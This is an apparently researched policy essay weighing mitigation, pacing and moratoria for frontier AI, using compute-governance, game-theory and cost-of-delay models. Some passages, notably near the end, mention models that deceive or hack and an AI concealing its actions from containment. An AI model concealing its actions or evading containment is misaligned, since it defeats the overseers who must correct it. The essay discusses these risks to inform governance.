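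Developers may also learn to train large models on chips spread across many places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens, or pieces of words, takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which is 6% of the draft agreement's limit. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a frontier model, but it makes rules about large clusters of chips less dependable. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small for governments to control.

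Some of the technology needed to verify a halt doesn't exist yet. Inspectors need to distinguish running an approved model from secretly training a new one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no known prototype that does this well enough to slow training substantially. Chips with built-in limits, including Krueger's, would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar system and proposes that governments keep the option of using it in case they come to believe that further development is too dangerous.

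The same powers could help an authoritarian government. One proposed way to detect forbidden research is to have software read everything users ask an AI model and everything it answers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a group as small as one to ten people could gain unrivalled power by building a superintelligence that obeys them. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, people would accept real surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that wasn't about to happen. Narrowing inspectors' legal powers and publishing how they use them would reduce the harm, but a future government could still be tempted to abuse a permanent inspectorate.

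### Whether rivals would agree

A common objection to a moratorium is that one country's restraint would help its rivals. Roussel and colleagues quote an American Enterprise Institute article's claim that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues largely agree. They expect an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

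Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when two self-interested countries would both pause. Each country chooses to race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins the contest safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries lose C. The chance of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

When the rival pauses, a country does best to pause too if

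C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

L is a country's chance of losing if both follow the same policy, and σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. For two evenly matched countries (L = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. If losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause.

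But mutual racing can also be stable. A country whose rival is racing should stop only if C is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country prefers to match the other, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. Below 1.6, both race.

In an uneven contest where the leader has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, the leader should pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes a mutual pause easier. In the even contest, reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

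This is a good argument against the view that racing is always in a country's interest. It is weaker support for an indefinite ban, because in this model one country eventually wins safely even when both pause. A country that expected the halt to last forever would give up that prize. The model also assumes that both countries know C and choose only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that verification problems could prevent a halt even if both countries wanted one.

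They also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a halt more likely. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which advocates such a halt.

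### How long an agreement could hold

Two countries might agree to a moratorium and later find that it no longer protects them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader halts alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress came from learning of the leader's discoveries. If both halt, each has to worry that the other will continue in secret.

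In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody responds in time, and 1 if both race. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time with probability p, cheating pays

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2.

Cheating is no better than complying if p, the chance that inspectors catch it, is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. So inspectors don't have to be near-perfect to deter cheating, although at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

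Inspectors have to find a secret programme before the follower overtakes the leader. Gan assumes that countries keep adding computing power during the halt, doubling it every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The time the follower needs to overtake falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to search harder to keep the same 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. The cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the halt, when the follower needs 6.9 months to overtake.

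The date is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and has no evidence for how governments value these outcomes, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the result is more useful, because it suggests that a halt on training will get harder to maintain while countries keep adding chips, even if neither side cheats. This supports restricting chips as well, as Krueger proposes. Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue but send new chips to monitored sites. If that works, it should slow the process Gan describes, because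 a secret programme couldn't easily use those chips. Neither approach clearly gives an agreement the decades that Scher and colleagues think it might need.

Gan also estimates how much a mutual pause would reduce the danger, using a scenario in which a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 24-month pause with continued safety research lowers this to 7% if the first country to reach the most advanced level can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If both countries continue to that level after the pause, the chance is 79%. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on what happens after the pause, and the follower's safety research matters as much as the leader's.

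### Three earlier halts

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience showed that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

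The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments had several advantages that an AI moratorium would lack. The field was small, most of its members depended on public funding, and no industry yet had billions of dollars at stake. Scientists also knew roughly which safeguards would let them resume work, namely physical barriers and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The halt doesn't seem to have slowed the field much, since researchers produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and American regulators approved it in 1982.

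In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Officials also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. They later exempted several projects, and in December 2017 they replaced the pause with a new process for reviewing proposals. The pause never covered research funded by other governments or private donors. A halt on federal funding would have even less effect on AI, because private companies pay for most frontier training.

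In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Italians could still reach it with software that hid their location. The authority published conditions, including clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. OpenAI made enough changes to bring the service back on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The regulator could act so quickly because it was dealing with one company that controlled its own product. It also asked for changes the company already knew how to make, whereas nobody yet knows how to build what the 2025 statement asks for.

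All three halts were narrow, and each ended when the people in charge had rules they were willing to rely on. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end similarly, once a new agency was ready to review models. The gain-of-function pause took a long time to end, even though the agencies already existed and the research involved only a few dozen laboratories. The new AI agency would have to hire staff and write its first rules while companies that couldn't develop their next models pressed it to finish quickly.

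## How mitigation, pacing and a moratorium compare

Pacing lies between a mitigation-first strategy, which leaves the speed of AI development to companies, and a moratorium, which stops some of that development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening a curve. AI would develop faster when security and resilience are in good shape, and slower when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, but also writes that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

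Many people inside the industry want the option to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so, though they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

### Amodei's proposals

In June, Amodei mainly wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he also wanted slower progress, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or hack anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how capable agents misbehave.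 Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His September plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

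In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants mandatory risk assessments and outside tests, and he wants the government to be able to block a model's training as well as its release. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A separate rule would block models whose safety hadn't kept up with their capabilities.

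Anthropic has begun with a weaker version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the company's voluntary steps. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for capability research, though safety researchers can use it. It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. The company's share price rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

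### How much time each measure would buy

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out the AI Futures Project's options for American regulators:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable;
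- a rule that companies can use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a cap on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The risk cap sounds strict, but if three companies each stayed exactly at the limit for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%.

The group has since estimated how long some measures would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers Amodei's ideas. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on capability research.

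| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year for an explosion in AI capabilities |

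Postponing one training run achieves little because the company's other research continues, whereas a waiting period achieves more by applying again to each new model. These figures come from one group's modelling and are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The figures and Amodei's view could both be right, because Anthropic can lose a good part of its lead in six weeks with almost no change to when somebody builds dangerous AI.

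Larsen and Dean's cap would also shift computing power from capability research to serving customers. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would wait longer for better models but get more use out of the existing ones.

The AI Futures Project is less keen on Amodei's rule for blocking unsafe models. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, so assessors might approve dangerous models under commercial pressure, or hold safe ones back too long. A limit on computing power avoids these judgments, but it slows safe and dangerous research alike.

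Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time researchers need. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the group's preferred deal, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* points out the obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China.

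### Who sets the pace

Amodei runs one of the companies that his plan would slow. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks AI companies shouldn't shape their own regulation. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) focuses on the outside evaluators, whom Amodei likens to the supervisors who work inside banks. Governments require banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation has no such backing. If the evaluator also earns a fifth of what people at the next desks earn, applying for a job at Anthropic is an obvious next step. Karpf expects the relationship to be closer to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

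The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports part of this objection, because it didn't cover OpenAI's own safeguards. In February, Anthropic gave up its 2023 promise on training, which is another reason not to rely on a pace a company sets for itself.

Amodei's November outline partly answers Karpf, because it would require companies to give evaluators access and would let the government block a model. But a legal right of access doesn't make evaluators independent. Someone other than the company would also have to pay them, and pay enough that they stay.

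### What delay costs

Delay is expensive if advanced AI would save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs this cost against the danger. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability x, or keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

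(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk up to about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom also models launching later, when it might be safer, rather than only now or never. Suppose that the risk of launching today is 20%. If people have 40 years left and die at a constant rate, about one in 40 dies each year. Waiting a year then reduces a person's 80% chance of living to see a successful launch by a fortieth, or 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if safety research lowers the risk by more than about that much. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls to 16%, then 12.8%, then 10.2%, and the best time to launch is after about three years. If research removes only a twentieth each year, the first year of waiting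 lowers the risk by one point, and it is better to launch at once.

Very fast research also makes the best delay short, because little danger remains after a few months. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and research is slow. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the delay, because the extra centuries then count for less.

A constant death rate overstates the harm of a short wait. It implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting a year in the example loses about 0.6 points instead of 2, so even the slow research would make the wait worthwhile.

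The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the omission reckless, especially from someone whose earlier work stressed how much the distant future matters. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also objects that the model adds up years of healthy life without considering what people want. Few would accept a large chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

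The point about consent is hard to answer. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgeon asks the patient first, whereas other people's decision to launch superintelligence could kill someone who had refused the risk.

### What delay buys

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it for safety research, and nobody has measured how fast that research reduces the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on that rate. The paper's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project judges that at full speed this would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

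A regulator wants to promise that the combined hazard rate for all companies will stay below about 5% a month and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay could let a rival overtake. The whole period can therefore last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which means about a 6% chance of getting through a month without catastrophe. That is 57 times the limit, so research has to halve the hazard

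log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 times.

If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. This fits within 30 months, but if research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Under Gan's main policy, companies use all their computing power for safety research for the first 12 months and make no progress on capabilities. They then follow their original development path a year late. Available computing power quadruples in that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

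Although Gan presents this plan as pacing, it begins with a year-long halt to capability research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 2% at the assumed productivity and 8% at the 69% threshold, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

The policy gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years, which looks modest because the later services are worth much more than the early ones. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a government imposing this. A version with 7.5 months of learning gives up 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of it over the first two. It leaves an 8% risk and keeps both promises only if research is as productive as assumed.

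The assumed productivity of safety research is a guess based on another guess. The AI Futures Project thinks a system of risk caps could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard. No experiment supports that figure. Many people also think 75% is much too high, but starting from a lower risk wouldn't change how productive research has to be, as long as the regulator tightened the limit in proportion.

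If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe, because dangerous models stay in use longer at each stage. In that case, reserving computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Gan's policy also relies on lessons from weak models applying to strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models get stronger, the policy can't meet both of its goals, even if safety research is as productive as assumed.

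Bostrom and Gan tend to disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom often finds it best to move quickly to high capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best, and a pause that begins after about month 16 usually adds more danger than it removes, because the model already in use is so dangerous. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons fade. When Gan assumes both, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9, but starting then reduces the risk by only about 3 points more than pausing immediately.

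Companies can also do more safety research without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research. In the model, this cuts a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. For the same loss to customers, the best policy tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. Much of the benefit that people expect from pacing may therefore come from extra safety research. But 51% is still a terrible risk, and getting it down to 8% took a far more disruptive policy.

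### Three harms under each strategy

The best strategy depends on the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence but writes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The table gives the main effect of each strategy on three harms, where a moratorium means a halt on training more capable models.

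| Harm | Mitigation | Pacing | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Platforms remove reported images within 48 hours | Almost none | Almost none |
| Software flaws found with AI | Developers publish fixes in weeks or months | Defenders get more time before the next jump in hacking skill | Hacking models stop improving wherever the halt applies |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Companies improve containment within weeks | Dangerous models arrive weeks to a year later | Dangerous models don't arrive while the halt holds |

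Only mitigation does much against sexual images made without consent. The tools for making them already exist, and some run on a phone, so neither a waiting period at Anthropic nor a limit on large training runs would stop people from using them. The Take It Down Act can get an image removed within days, though it also restricts some lawful speech. It fails when victims don't find an image or nobody enforces the deadline for removing it.

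A moratorium could stop image generators from becoming somewhat more realistic, but only if it covered small, specialised models. Most proposals focus on the largest general-purpose models, and extending them to small, specialised ones would stop much harmless work.

Pacing legislation could weaken protection for victims if Congress overrode state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but is open to federal law overriding state rules on deepfakes and child safety. That would leave victims with less protection unless the federal rules were at least as strong.

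Mitigation is necessary but slow for software flaws found with AI. The PHP fix took about ten weeks. Repairs take engineers' time, and a hasty patch occasionally causes an outage. The strategy fails if attackers find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them.

Pacing helps only if defenders can use the extra time. Take again a hospital that needs 12 months to prepare for a hacking capability that open-weight models match 6 months after a closed model's release. If the developer finishes the closed model 3 months later than planned and releases it immediately, the hospital is still exposed for 6 months. If the developer instead finishes on time, gives defenders the model and waits 3 months before releasing it to everyone, the hospital's exposure falls to

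12 − (3 + 6) = 3 months.

Project Glasswing works this way, and so could Anthropic's pause on general releases. Ordinary customers have to wait for a better model, and the delay is wasted if a competitor releases an equally capable one in the meantime or if the hospital has no money to prepare.

A moratorium wouldn't remove the hacking ability of existing models, and criminals already have capable ones. A worldwide halt would give defenders time to work through their backlog of unrepaired flaws before attackers got better tools. But it would also deny defenders better tools for writing and testing repairs, the work where they are furthest behind. If the halt didn't cover the companies that publish open-weight models, attackers would keep getting stronger tools.

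To reduce the risk of losing control of a frontier model, companies can improve containment quickly and fairly cheaply, as OpenAI tried to do when it paused training for two weeks. Better containment may be enough for agents that make little effort to hide their actions, but it would fail against an AI system that concealed them or did permanent damage before anyone noticed.

Pacing gives researchers time to look for better methods. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, although preparing would make the policy less burdensome and more effective. Society loses almost nothing from a 14-day wait, but Gan's strictest policy would mean 30 months without AI services. Pacing fails if safety research is unproductive or if a foreign rival catches up.

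A moratorium is the only one of the three that could prevent a much more dangerous model from being built for decades. A national halt could begin quickly, but a worldwide one would need an agreement between rival powers and inspection methods that don't fully exist. It would also postpone medical advances. A moratorium fails if a government trains a model in secret, and it achieves much less if it ends before anyone has learned how to control the next generation of models. Because it leaves existing models in use, it has to start before those are dangerous.

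A government that puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a million has little reason to go beyond good containment. If a government thinks the chance is several per cent, containment alone is hard to defend. The choice between pacing and a halt then depends on how many years of research it expects to need and whether its rivals would stop too.

### Combining the strategies

Governments don't have to choose only one of these approaches. Rules on fake nudes and help for software maintainers are worth having at any speed of AI development. Pacing also depends on mitigation, because a delay does little good unless somebody uses it for safety research and repairs.

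Pacing and a moratorium need many of the same tools. Larsen and Dean want each company to log how it uses its computing power and an independent auditor to check the figures. An auditor who can verify that a company uses 15% of its chips for capability research can also verify that it uses none. In a report on automated AI research, IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Governments can start building these tools while AI development continues, without first agreeing on whether they will ever need a halt.

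Lifland and Amodei differ on what to do first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. Amodei wants to keep developing AI at a slower pace, and would stop only if he concluded that nobody could build it safely. Lifland's order protects people better if dangerous AI is very close. But it gives up more of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree, although a pause would also slow Chinese companies, since they learn from American models.

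Some of these policies can't be combined. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would give them 70% of the computing power, while Gan's strictest policy would give them none until the end of the dangerous period. Open-weight models are also difficult to combine with a slowdown. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI development would probably have to ask developers to hold back their strongest weights for a while, and then find another way to give hospitals and small software teams the tools they need to defend themselves.
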